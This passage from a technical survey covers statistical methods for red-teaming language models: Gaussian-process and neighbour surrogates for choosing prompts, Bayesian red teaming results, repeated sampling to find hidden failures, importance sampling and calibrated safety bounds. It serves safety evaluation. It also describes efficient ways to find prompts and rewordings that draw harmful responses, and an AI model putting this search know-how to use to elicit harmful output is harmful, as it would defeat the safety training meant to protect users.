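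With a single result, no noise and the same prior for every prompt, both formulas simplify. If the correlation between the tried prompt and another is ρ, the other's expected score moves by ρ times the difference between the tried prompt's observed and expected scores, and its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Suppose a judge gives scores from −1 to 1, with anything above 0 counting as harmful. The prior mean is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the first query scores 0.6.

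| Correlation with the tried prompt | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.48 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 90% |

Unlike the neighbour count, this surrogate can learn from near misses. If the first query had scored −0.1, harmless but close to the threshold, the probability for the closely related prompt would still rise from 16% to 27%. This helps when harmful responses are rare, because a search may go through hundreds of harmless responses before finding the first harmful one.

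The surrogate's variance depends on which prompts the tester has tried, not on their scores. A surprising result therefore leaves the same variance at nearby prompts as an expected one would, unless the tester refits the kernel.

The same method works for molecules if the kernel is changed. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) used it on about 20,000 molecules, with a kernel based on the proportion of structural features that two molecules share. The method's main practical limit is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of results.

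### Bayesian red teaming

In 2023, Lee and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to red teaming and called the method *Bayesian red teaming*. The models they tested are now old, and the judge for chatbots was a classifier of offensive language. The experiments are still informative because they compare the method with random sampling on many different pools.

The basic version starts with 50 random prompts. A Gaussian process called the *selector* then learns to predict the judge's score from a prompt's embedding. The program uses these predictions to pick ten more prompts, adds their results and repeats until the budget runs out. To save time, it fits the selector to at most 1,000 results, spread widely over the embedding space.

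The program ranks prompts by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a prompt's score would exceed a reference value *f*⁺, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(*x*) = E[max(*f*(*x*) − *f*⁺, 0)].

The reference is normally the best score so far, which suits a search for a single maximum but suits red teaming badly. Once the tester had found a response scoring 0.6, a prompt certain to score 0.3 would have no expected improvement, although its response would also be harmful. Lee and colleagues therefore cap the scores in the reference at 0, the threshold for harm. Leaving diversity aside, the second prompt then has an expected improvement of 0.3. An untried prompt from the example above, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, gets about 0.04 because its response might be harmful. The rule therefore rewards uncertainty, but it is myopic because it accounts only for the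 next query.

The program subtracts a penalty from each prompt's score to keep the finds varied. The penalty is λ times the overlap between the prompt's wording and that of the positives found so far. Self-BLEU measures this overlap by comparing words and pairs of words. The program raises λ by 1% whenever the overlap among the positives exceeds a set limit and lowers it when the overlap is well below the limit.

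A second version also edits prompts. Its selector predicts the highest score a prompt could get with up to three words replaced, and a second Gaussian process, the *editor*, chooses the replacements.

#### Results with 20,000 queries

Lee and colleagues compared both versions with random choice and with a fixed ranking of the pool by how offensive each prompt was. They also tested two methods that generate new prompts, one by showing a language model examples from the pool and one by fine-tuning a model on known positives. Both generators had an advantage because they used the tested model's responses to the whole pool, which could require a million extra queries.

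The table gives the percentage of queries that drew an offensive response from BlenderBot-3B. Language models wrote the queries in the Bloom and OPT pools, and those in the other pools came from collections of conversations. The second row gives an estimate of the highest percentage any search could reach without editing queries, based on the size of each pool and the percentage under random choice.

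| Method | Bloom | OPT | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| Perfect search of the pool (estimate) | 40 | 100 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 79 |
| Selector | 10.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Ranking by prompt offensiveness | 7.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
| Selector with offensiveness score | 12.4 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
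| Generation from examples (Bloom) | 5.4 | 30.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 30.2 |
| Generation from examples (OPT-1.3B) | 7.4 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 12.0 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Selector and editor | 39.1 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
| Selector and editor with offensiveness score | 41.2 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 40.2 | 66.4 |

The selector's lift over random choice ranges from 2 to 13. Some of the low figures are due to small pools. ConvAI2 has 116,000 prompts and only about 1,300 positives, and the selector found roughly two-thirds of them. On Empathetic Dialogues it found nearly four-fifths of the positives, so a better surrogate could not have added much.

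On the OPT pool, the selector's rate was only 11.4%, even though the pool contained about 21,000 positives. Ranking the prompts by offensiveness reached 41.5%. The diversity penalty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the selector's finds were more varied than the limit required. When Lee and colleagues gave the selector the offensiveness score as an extra feature, its rate rose to 52.5%, so the embedding alone seems to have missed information about tone that the score supplied. The result also depended on the tested model. Against another chatbot, GODEL-large, the selector reached 40.8% on the same pool without the extra feature.

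Static ranking can also do worse than random choice. In a test on stored GPT-3 continuations with 10,000 queries, random choice found toxic continuations 34.1% of the time, and ranking by prompt toxicity found them 24.0% of the time. The selector reached 50.6% without the toxicity score and 59.1% with it. Because the selector learns from results, it can use a feature even when its relation to harm is the opposite of what a tester would expect.

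The method also worked on the newer systems in the study. With 5,000 queries against Friend chat, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the selector raised the rate from 10.7% to 40.4%. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, it raised the share of prompts that triggered the safety filter from 5.5% to 27.6%.

A surrogate trained on a judge's scores also learns the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues had people check 500 of the selector-and-editor prompts on ConvAI2. The classifier had marked 224 as positive, and a majority of three human raters agreed on 131 of them, or 58%. Agreement was lower for the two generation methods they checked, at 38% and 28%, so the search had not exploited the classifier's errors more than those methods had.

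#### What followed

Later work has mostly either combined surrogates with language models that write prompts or replaced the surrogates. In *AutoODD* (2025), a language model proposes test inputs, and a Gaussian process overrides it for a set share of the queries. The Gaussian process helped more as the space of inputs grew. In small spaces it did about as well as random overrides, because it had few points to learn from. Overriding the language model worked better than giving it the Gaussian process's predictions to use in its reasoning. *Active Attacks* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that generates the prompts. Other testers have kept the pool of prompts and changed the surrogate. Broadwater and Broadwater, for example, used gradient-boosted trees to rank prompts for further sampling.

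### Learning the prior from other models

A new Gaussian process contains no information about which prompts are difficult. *ProEval*, by Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), presents two ways to address this by learning the prior from earlier evaluations.

One way to build a surrogate requires other models' results on the same prompts. The prior mean for a prompt is the average score of those models, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the covariance between two prompts measures how strongly failure on one is associated with failure on the other. Suppose models 1 and 2 failed on prompts A and B, models 3 and 4 failed on C, and none failed on D. The prior mean is 0.5 for A, B and C, and 0 for D. If a new model then fails on A, and the noise variance equals A's prior variance, the predicted failure score rises to 0.75 for B and falls to 0.25 for C. The calculation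 doesn't use the prompts' wording, so this surrogate can link prompts that are worded very differently.

Prompt D shows the weakness of this approach. None of the earlier models failed on it, so its prior mean and variance are both 0, and no result on another prompt can change the prediction. This surrogate therefore can't lead a tester to a failure that none of the earlier models had, which may be the kind of failure a safety test is meant to find.

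The other way is to start from a text embedding and tune it on the earlier results, so that prompts that the same models tend to fail on move closer together. The surrogate can then make predictions for prompts that no model has answered.

#### Results on fixed pools

To find failures in a fixed pool, the program keeps the prompts whose predicted score plus β standard deviations reaches a failure threshold, then picks the one with the largest variance. This rule explores among prompts that look likely to cause a failure, whereas the greedy policy would pick the one that looks most likely to.

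Huang and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 queries per run. The pools came from StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several implied steps) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table compares random choice with the surrogate that uses an untuned embedding.

| | StrategyQA, random | StrategyQA, surrogate | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 17.3% | 48.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
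| Queries up to the first failure | 9.3 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Embedding diversity | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Evenness across topics | 68.4% | 71.9% | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Overall diversity | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The lift is 2.8 on StrategyQA and 4.3 on GSM8K. The failures found were less varied overall because they lay closer together in the embedding, although they were spread slightly more evenly over topics. Tuning the embedding on other models' results didn't help, as the failure rates of 46.0% and 28.0% were slightly lower than without tuning.

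These failures are wrong answers to reasoning questions, not harmful responses. The study also includes safety datasets, such as ToxicChat, but there the models act as raters, and a failure is a rating that disagrees with a human's. Wrong answers were also far more common than harmful responses usually are. With β at 0, the rule selects only from prompts that are at least 50% likely to fail. If one prompt in a thousand fails, there may be no such prompts until the tester has found the first few failures, so β would need to be higher at the start.

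### Where surrogates fail

#### Starting without a positive

A search that starts with 50 random prompts has a 67% chance of finding no positives among them if the prevalence is 0.8%, as in the Bloom pool. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the chance is 95%. Without any positives, a nearest-neighbour model has only negatives to learn from. In a pool of 10,000 prompts with 50 neighbours each, about 78% of the prompts would have no labelled neighbour after 50 random queries, so they would get the same probability. A Gaussian process can still learn from graded scores. A tester can often avoid the problem by starting from a failure found in an earlier test, as the drug searches started from a known active compound.

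Complex surrogates may need many queries before they become reliable. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to imitate a hate-speech classifier as part of a fairness audit. The model needed about 500 queries to imitate the classifier well. With fewer, it often got the direction of a disparity between groups right but its size badly wrong. The audit therefore used the surrogate only to measure how varied the queries were, not to choose them by its predictions. A tester with a budget of 500 queries would have used them all by the time such a surrogate became reliable.

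#### Similar topics with different framing

General-purpose embeddings tend to group prompts by subject, but a harmful response may depend on the stated purpose, the tone or the role the user adopts. If all the prompts on one topic are neighbours and the tester has found one positive among them, a greedy policy with γ at 0.1 would make nine failed attempts on that topic before an unexplored prompt looked equally promising. With γ at 0.001, it would take 999, so the policy would probably exhaust the topic first. The policy would move on sooner if the surrogate had a suitable feature for framing, as the offensiveness score on the OPT pool suggests.

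The tested model's reasoning is another possible feature. Huang and colleagues combined the embedding of each question with that of the model's reasoning, which reduced their estimation error on six of seven benchmarks. The tester has to run the model to obtain the reasoning, so this feature can only reduce the amount of judging.

#### Probabilities of the wrong size

A surrogate is *calibrated* if about 20% of the prompts to which it gives a 20% probability turn out to be positive. Search makes calibration harder. Prompts reach the top of a ranking partly because the surrogate overestimates their probability, so their actual positive rate tends to be lower than predicted. Checking calibration also uses up queries. With 100 results from prompts at a predicted 20%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. At a predicted 1%, the tester would expect only one positive in 100 results.

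A Gaussian process is poorly suited to scores that are only 0 or 1, because it treats them as normally distributed and can predict values outside that range. Huang and colleagues accepted this to keep the formulas exact. They also tried a version designed for yes-or-no outcomes, which needs approximations and often did worse. On StrategyQA, its error in estimating the failure rate was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the tuned embedding.

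#### Priors from dissimilar models

A learned prior can make results worse if the earlier models fail in different ways from the model being tested. Huang and colleagues measured this by estimating failure rates on GSM8K with priors from every possible pair of earlier models. The worst pairs gave estimation errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did. They did not report a similar figure for finding failures.

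The effect also appears across the tested models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prior from other models' results gave a smaller error than random sampling on all nine datasets. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which behaved unlike most of the others, the prior gave a smaller error on only three of seven. As a safeguard, the program groups models by their past results, uses only the models in the tested model's group, and makes no estimate if that group has fewer than three members.

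Even results from earlier versions of the same system can mislead a surrogate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, studied surrogates for agents trained by reinforcement learning, using the pass or fail results recorded during training. When they re-ran 4,547 parking tasks with the final agent, 71 recorded failures (about 60%) had become passes, and 20 passes had become failures, making up nearly a third of the current failures. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A language model whose developer has just trained it to refuse known bad prompts could change at least as much.

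### Smoothness in molecules and prompts

All of these surrogates except the one built from other models' results assume *smoothness*, meaning that items close together in the feature space tend to have the same label. Chemists can measure how well this assumption holds. *A semi-supervised learning framework for quantitative structure-activity regression modelling* (2020) estimates a compound's chance of being active from its distance to the compounds with known results, by comparing how often active compounds lie at each distance with how often compounds in general do. Smoothness fails at what chemists call activity cliffs, where a small change in structure makes a large difference to activity.

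The evidence for smoothness is thinner for prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater's finding that prompts near known failures fail more often supports the assumption, as does the selector's lift of 13 on the Bloom pool. But the signal looks weaker than in chemistry. The Bloom pool's prevalence of 0.8% is close to the average of 0.5% in the drug pools of the previous section, yet the selector found a positive with only 10% of its queries, when a perfect search could have reached 40%. The greedy drug search with the ECFP4 fingerprint found an active compound with 58% of its queries, out of a possible rate of nearly 100%. A difference in smoothness may not explain the whole gap, because the drug searches began with a known active, had no diversity penalty and perhaps used unusually easy pools.

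On ConvAI2, editing prompts by replacing at most three words raised the positive rate from 4.3% to 44.0%, so many harmless prompts must lie within a few words of a harmful one. A surrogate could still be useful, since the editor chose its replacements with a Gaussian process over the same kind of embedding, but it is hard to say how much the Gaussian process's predictions contributed without a comparison with random replacements.

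Before relying on a neighbour-based surrogate, a tester can use stored results to check whether prompts closer to a known positive are more likely to be positive. The tester groups prompts by their distance from the nearest known positive and compares the groups' positive rates. If the rate is the same at every distance, that measure of similarity doesn't help the surrogate predict harm, and the tester should look for other features before using queries on a search.

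## How many times to sample each prompt

A language model's responses to the same prompt vary, so a prompt may get nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Each prompt has a *per-prompt failure probability*, *p*, the chance that one response to it under fixed settings is harmful. The tester can therefore send the next query to a new prompt or to one that has produced only harmless responses so far. A chemist doesn't face this choice, because they treat a compound's label as fixed.

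### The chance of at least one failure

If each response is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* responses are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Per-prompt failure probability | 1 sample | 5 samples | 150 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
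| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 63% |

If a prompt produces a harmful response with a small probability *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. A run of harmless responses only puts an upper limit on *p*. Even if *p* were 45%, five harmless responses in a row would happen one time in twenty. A run of 150 would be that likely if *p* were 2%, and a run of 10,000 if *p* were 0.03%.

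The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that no response affects the next. Separate calls to an unchanged model nearly meet these assumptions, but a provider may update the model during a long run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that you also can't use the formula to infer a single *p* from the combined results of a group of prompts. If half of a set of requests fail at least once in 100 tries, every request might have a *p* of 0.7%, or half of them might fail every time and the rest never.

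The value of *p* also depends on the sampling settings, most importantly temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure probabilities rose with temperature but did not fall to zero at low temperatures.

Keita Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure probabilities climbed from near zero with few samples and levelled off after a moderate number. Such a climb shouldn't be expected in general, because the share of harmful responses is correct on average at any *n* and extra samples only reduce its scatter. The number of prompts that have failed at least once does climb with *n*, as Broadwater and Broadwater found in their runs of 5 and 150 responses per prompt.

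### Ten thousand responses per prompt

Angell and colleagues sampled each prompt many more times. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, and added no attack wording. Five small open models answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. An automated judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

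| Model | Requests with a harmful response when the model always takes the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With a moderate number of samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful responses to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B did.

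Counts like these are very sensitive to the judge. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a prompt that never produces a harmful response still has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful label in 10,000 samples. But even if judging errors produced all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000. Errors at that rate would alone put a harmful label on about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, far fewer than 74%. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' answers, which may not be true.

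A cruder judge can make the count almost meaningless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. Other judges gave very different success rates for the same answers.

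### Counting responses or counting prompts

How a tester should divide the budget between new prompts and repeats depends on what the tester counts as a success. The reward could be the number of harmful responses, which might suit a tester collecting examples to train a safety classifier. That tester would keep sampling a prompt that fails half the time. If the reward is instead the number of distinct prompts that fail, the tester drops a prompt after its first harmful response.

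The choice can reverse the order of queries. Suppose two queries remain and there are two unrelated prompts. Prompt A is known to fail 30% of the time. Prompt B has a 25% chance of always failing, and otherwise it never fails.

If every harmful response counts, starting with A gives at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 harmful responses on average. Starting with B gives 0.25 from the first query. If that query succeeds, the second goes to B again and is certain to succeed. If it fails, the second goes to A. The total is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725. The tester should therefore start with B, although it is less likely to succeed on the first query, because a success there can be repeated. This is a bandit problem, and rules such as Thompson sampling exist for it.

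If each prompt counts only once, starting with B gives 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, because the second query goes to A either way. If the first query goes to A, the second goes to B after a harmful response and to A again after a harmless one, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.585. The prompt more likely to produce a harmful response should now come first. Counting prompts suits a search for weaknesses better, since the fiftieth harmful response to one prompt adds little to the first.

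### Breadth or depth

A tester rarely knows *p*, but can describe what is plausible with a *beta distribution*. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its two parameters act like counts of harmful and harmless responses seen beforehand. After *n* harmless responses, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), so the chance that the next sample is harmful is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

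Each harmless response lowers this chance. So if all prompts start with the same distribution, an untried prompt is always a better choice than one that has given a harmless response. The tester should sample every prompt in the pool once before sampling any twice, then resample the ones that haven't yet produced a harmful response.

Sampling the same prompt many times becomes worthwhile when the tester has reason to think that some prompts are riskier than others. Suppose one prompt has a prior of Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%, and each fresh prompt has a prior of Beta(0.1, 19.9), with a mean of 0.5%. After *n* harmless responses, the riskier prompt's chance of producing a harmful response on the next sample is 1/(20 + *n*). This stays above 0.5% until *n* reaches 180, so the tester should sample this prompt up to 180 times before trying a fresh one.

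How long to persist with a prompt depends on how failure probabilities are spread across the pool, as well as on their mean. Beta(0.1, 1.9) has the same 5% mean as Beta(1, 19), but after *n* harmless responses the chance that the next one is harmful is 0.1/(2 + *n*), which falls to 0.5% after only 18. Under this distribution, most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often, so a short run of harmless responses is good evidence that a prompt is one of those that almost never fail. Under Beta(1, 19), failure probabilities of a few per cent are common, and such prompts will often produce a long run of harmless responses.

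#### Why looking ahead adds nothing for unrelated prompts

If the prompts are independent and each counts once, the greedy policy is optimal for any budget, because sampling a prompt never makes it a better choice for the next sample. After a harmful response, sampling the prompt again adds nothing, and after a harmless one, its chance of giving a harmful response next time is the same or lower, whatever the prior.

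To see why this is enough, suppose prompt A currently has the highest chance of a find, but a tester plans to sample another prompt first. The tester could instead sample A first, then follow the original plan but skip its first query to A. If the original plan would have reached A within the budget, both plans collect the same responses in a different order. Otherwise, the new plan gains a query to A and loses the original plan's last query, which had no better chance of a find than A because no prompt's chance rises during the search. The change therefore never reduces the expected number of finds, and repeating it at every later step turns any plan into the greedy one.

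The same logic applies when the tester must decide in advance how many times to sample each prompt. Each extra sample of a prompt adds less to its chance of failing at least once than the previous one did, so the tester can assign samples one at a time, each to the prompt where it adds most. *CoBA-RL* (2026) uses this property to divide responses among prompts when training a language model. In theory, its greedy method and dynamic programming give identical allocations. For 512 prompts and 8,192 responses, the greedy method took 0.124 seconds and dynamic programming took 115 seconds.

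Looking ahead, as ENS does, therefore pays only when one prompt's result changes the estimate for another.

### Finding hidden failures

A *hidden failure* is a prompt that gives no harmful response in a few samples but gives at least one when sampled many times. Broadwater and Broadwater measured how common they are and how well a tester can guess which prompts are hidden failures. They sampled at a low temperature of 0.2, using 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark organised by the risk categories in regulations and company policies.

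After five responses per prompt, 4,923 prompts had not failed on Qwen 2.5 7B and 5,610 had not failed on Gemma 3n E4B. In the separate run of 150 responses, 790 of the 4,923 (16.0%) failed on Qwen and 214 of the 5,610 (3.8%) failed on Gemma.

A beta distribution fitted to the small run predicts this fairly closely. For Qwen, Beta(0.044, 0.546) matches both the overall rate of harmful responses and the number of failing prompts. It predicts hidden failures in 14% of the unresolved prompts. For Gemma, the fitted distribution is about Beta(0.007, 1.08), which predicts only 2.3%, so Gemma must have more prompts with small failure probabilities than this distribution implies.

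Both fits have a very small *a*, which means that harmful responses are concentrated in a few prompts. In the large run, prompts that drew any harmful response from Qwen did so in 28% of samples on average. The chance that a prompt's next response is harmful therefore drops quickly after harmless ones. In the Qwen fit, it is 7.5% for an untried prompt, 2.8% after one harmless response and 0.8% after five.

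#### Ranking the unresolved prompts

Every unresolved prompt has the same record of five harmless responses, so any ranking has to use other information. Broadwater and Broadwater trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict failures in the small run from each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text. They scored each prompt with a version of the model trained on no other prompt with the same intent. They then checked how many of the top-ranked tenth failed in the large run.

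For Qwen, 201 of the top 493 prompts (40.8%) failed, a lift of 2.54 out of a possible maximum of about 6.2. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 (7.1%) failed, a lift of 1.87 out of a possible maximum of about 10. The table compares this ranking with simpler ones.

| Ranking of unresolved prompts | Lift in the top tenth, Qwen | Lift in the top tenth, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
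| Average similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on embedding and text | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Trees on embedding and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Trees on all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Counting failures among neighbours works almost as well as the trained trees. The 95% confidence interval for the trees on embedding and text runs from 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and from 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma, and both intervals include the results of both neighbour methods. A tester could therefore start with the simple neighbour count from the previous section. The Gemma interval is wide enough that it also includes the result of ranking by length.

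A smaller test on the StrongREJECT requests, with 5 and then 25 responses from Qwen, supports the same conclusion but produced too few failures to add much evidence. For example, with a safety instruction in the system prompt, there were only two hidden failures, and the top tenth contained one of them.

#### How much the judge matters

The 80% agreement between the automated judge and a human corresponds to a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.598. The human, one of the researchers, scored the 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had labelled 90 responses as failures, and the human agreed with 73 of them (81%). The human also found 23 failures among the 110 responses the judge had passed.

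The more times each prompt is sampled, the more likely the judge is to wrongly flag at least one harmless response. Even if no unresolved prompt could fail, a judge that mislabelled one harmless response in 3,900 would produce Gemma's hidden failure rate of 3.8%, and one error in 860 would produce Qwen's 16.0%. Errors spread evenly over the prompts would not explain the lift, so the ranking must reflect some difference between prompts. Part of that difference could be how easily they confuse the judge.

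A person can fix this by checking the first response labelled harmful for each prompt and resuming sampling if the label is wrong. For the hidden failures on both models, they would initially read about 1,000 of the 1.7 million responses in the large runs.

#### Fifteen samples each or 150 for a few

The experiment tests whether hidden failures are predictable, and its allocation of samples is deliberately simple. It ranks the prompts once, from the small run, and doesn't update the ranking during the large run. In a live search, a failure on one prompt could immediately move its neighbours up the list. The tester could also stop sampling a prompt once it has failed, but this would save nothing on the 59% of top-ranked Qwen prompts and 93% of Gemma ones that never failed, which would still use all 150 samples.

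Taking 150 samples of each prompt in the top tenth uses as many samples as taking 15 more of every unresolved prompt. The fitted beta distributions predict that the even allocation would find about 290 failing prompts on Qwen and 50 on Gemma, compared with the 201 and 40 found by sampling only the top tenth. These predictions suggest that 150 samples per prompt is too many, even when the prompts are ranked well.

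The best allocation would use the ranking and move on from each prompt sooner. If beta distributions of equal weight describe the top tenth and the rest, then after about 15 further harmless responses a top-ranked Qwen prompt is no more promising than a lower-ranked prompt with no extra samples. This estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, and replaying the stored responses could check it. A tester who specifically wants failures with very low probabilities still needs to sample each prompt many times.

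### Estimating a small probability

When *p* is 0.01%, estimating it by simply sampling and counting takes tens of thousands of responses. Even when *p* is larger, 10,000 responses give only a rough estimate. If 10 of them are harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a different model and correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe variant of the tested model that gives harmful responses more often. For each response *x* that the variant writes, they calculate how likely the tested model and the variant were to write exactly that text. The estimate from *k* responses is

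*p̂* = (1/*k*) · the sum over harmful responses *x* of [probability of *x* under the tested model / probability of *x* under the variant].

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time and the variant 20% of the time, and every harmful response is 200 times as likely under the variant. In 500 samples, the variant gives about 100 harmful responses, each with a weight of 1/200. The estimate is 100 × (1/200) / 500 = 0.1%, the correct value. Sampling the tested model directly 500 times would give no harmful responses about 61% of the time.

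The weights vary from response to response, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. The ratio for a whole response is a product over all its words, so small differences between the models multiply. To keep the variant close to the tested model, the researchers can blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or let the variant write only the opening and the tested model write the rest. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings that should give the least variable estimates.

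The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. The method also worked for estimating how often innocuous questions led to flattery or made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where these were rare.

The main restriction is that the method requires access to the tested model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers make the variant by adding a vector to these activations. Developers and anyone testing a model with public weights can do this, but outside evaluators who can only send prompts and read responses cannot. The method also only estimates *p* and doesn't provide an observed failure of the tested model, since the variant wrote the harmful text. In a search, it is most useful for choosing which prompts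 to sample heavily and estimating roughly how many samples each will need.

#### Rewording as an alternative to depth

Because each estimate took less computation, the researchers could also measure how much wording matters. They had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, without any attempt to get round the safety training. The probability of a harmful response often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the rewording most likely to produce a harmful response.

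A tester would need 5,000 samples of the original on average to see one failure, whereas sampling each of the 25 rewordings once takes 25 queries and has at least a 45% chance of finding one. This is an extreme case, because it compares the original with the worst of the 25 rewordings, but it suggests trying rewordings before taking thousands of samples of a prompt that rarely produces a failure. Such large differences between near-identical requests also limit how well an embedding-based surrogate can work.

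### Stopping early with a valid bound

A tester may also want to tell a developer how long a prompt is likely to remain safe under repeated use. The natural measure is *T*, the number of samples up to and including the first harmful one. If responses are independent, *T* has a mean of 1/*p*, and the chance that it is at least *L* is (1 − *p*)ᴸ⁻¹. The mean can be a misleading safety margin. If *p* is 1%, the mean is 100 samples, but the largest *L* for which *T* has at least a 90% chance of reaching *L* is only 11.

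The tester stops sampling most prompts before seeing a failure, and then knows only that *T* is larger than the number of samples taken. Statisticians call this a *censored* result. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient leaves a trial, and their standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, also works for failures of AI systems. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses it to estimate how many attack strategies it takes to get a harmful result from an AI agent.

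Suppose a tester plans 10 samples for each of 40 prompts and 50 samples for each of another 60. Ten of the 100 prompts fail within the first 10 samples, leaving 90% safe. Of the remaining 90 prompts, 40 stop there and 50 continue. Five of those 50 fail by the fiftieth sample, so 90% of them stay safe. The estimated share of prompts still safe after 50 samples is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which means an estimated 19% would have failed. Dividing the 15 observed failures by 100 prompts would give only 15%, because that counts the 40 prompts that stopped at 10 samples as safe through all 50.

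#### Bounds for individual prompts

The Kaplan–Meier curve describes a whole set of prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives each new prompt its own lower bound on *T*, designed to hold for at least 90% of prompts.

They first train a model that predicts *T* from the prompt, then check its predictions on a separate calibration set because they may be wrong. Before sampling each calibration prompt, they decide at random whether to run it, up to a limit based on its predicted bound. They stop a run early if a harmful response appears, because *T* is then known. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being run counts four times, to represent similar prompts that were not run. From these weighted results, they estimate how often a harmful response appears before the predicted bound, and choose the highest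 bounds for which this estimate is at most 10%.

The tester can use the lottery to control how many samples are drawn. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the researchers choose the chances that minimise the average weight within the sampling budget. Each prompt's chance of a run is then inversely proportional to the square root of the run's planned length, up to a maximum of one. A prompt that needs 400 samples thus gets half the chance of a prompt that needs 100. A simpler rule that gives both prompts the same expected number of samples would give the first a quarter of the second's chance.

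Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentence openings. Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and a classifier labelled toxic text. With the optimised lottery, coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and the bounds became higher and more informative as the budget grew. A scheme that drew run lengths independently of the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

The experiment used many more responses than the calibration budget suggests. Training the prediction model took 500 responses for each of about 50,000 prompts, or 25 million of the roughly 30 million responses in the experiment. The 90% guarantee holds on average over new prompts from the same source, so it doesn't cover prompts that testers pick because their bounds are unusually low or high, as testers searching for failures tend to do.

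#### Changing the plan during sampling

In this method, the planned length of a run can depend on the prompt but not on the responses. If a tester stopped sampling prompts whose early responses looked very safe, the remaining long runs would come mostly from risky prompts, and the tester would underestimate how long a typical prompt stays safe. Extending only the runs that look safe would cause an overestimate, which is worse for a safety test.

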